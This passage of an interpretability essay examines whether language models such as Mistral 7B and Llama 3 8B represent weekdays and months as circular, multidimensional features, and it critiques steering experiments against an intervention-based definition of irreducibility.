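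The reverse experiment is more convincing because the search did not have to return to the curve, although the match was fairly weak in the task about ages. The paper also reports that distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks, but any two curves that pass through the same values in order, at roughly even spacing, will have a correlation close to 1.

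These results support a curved path over a straight one. Whether a plane is better than a single direction is a separate question. If the weekdays lay on a flat circle, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would lie in the same plane as the circle, so a block that spanned the plane would contain both paths and give no reason to choose either.

The jumps also suggest that the weekday curve at layer 28 is not simply a flat circle. If it were, and the day were read from the angle, about 29% of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would lie in the wedges for Wednesday and Thursday. Either the curve bends through more dimensions, or the signal near the centre is too weak to outweigh unrelated tokens.

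Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces by giving a language model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed only the predicted row, and steering along the other changed only the column. This shows that the model uses both coordinates, but since they can be changed independently, they could be two separate features instead of one two-dimensional feature.

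### Does the network use the plane as one unit?

Editing the weekday circle changes the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so both models use information in that plane. But this doesn't show that they use the plane as one unit. Suppose one direction represents whether a text is in French and a perpendicular direction represents whether it is in the past tense. Swapping the plane between two texts would transfer both language and tense, and would work just as well as swapping a true two-dimensional feature. The results for weekdays and months also don't show that other features are multidimensional.

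The alternative definition of reducibility that Engels and colleagues considered, which is based on interventions, gives a stricter test. Let M be the part of the network after the chosen layer, and h a summary of its output, such as the day with the highest logit. A projection P defines a representation space if, for every pair of prompts i and j,

h(M((I − P)xᵢ + Pxⱼ)) = h(M(xⱼ))

Swapping only the part of the activation inside this space must always produce the other prompt's answer. The space is minimal if no lower-dimensional space passes this test, and a minimal space with more than one dimension counts as a multidimensional representation.

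It is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

This means the network could process the two parts separately, add the outputs and get the same answer. Taken literally, the definition requires each part to pass the swap test alone, so no minimal space could be reducible. The equation is more useful if P₁ and P₂ can be any perpendicular parts of P.

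The circle interventions do not meet this standard. Their published results are an average change in logits instead of the answer for every pair, and they replace the rest of the activation with an average instead of leaving it in place. They also don't test whether a single direction would have been enough. One could test this by finding the direction whose swap changes the answer most often and comparing it with the plane.

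A plane could pass the test of minimality and still fail the test of irreducibility. If the rest of the network acts linearly on the plane, the two sides of the equation are equal whatever shape the points form. Adding a fixed number of days to the starting day rotates the circle, and a rotation is linear. A network could therefore do weekday arithmetic by rotating the circle and still count as processing its two axes separately. The case for calling the circle one feature would then have to rest on its statistics and its continuity.
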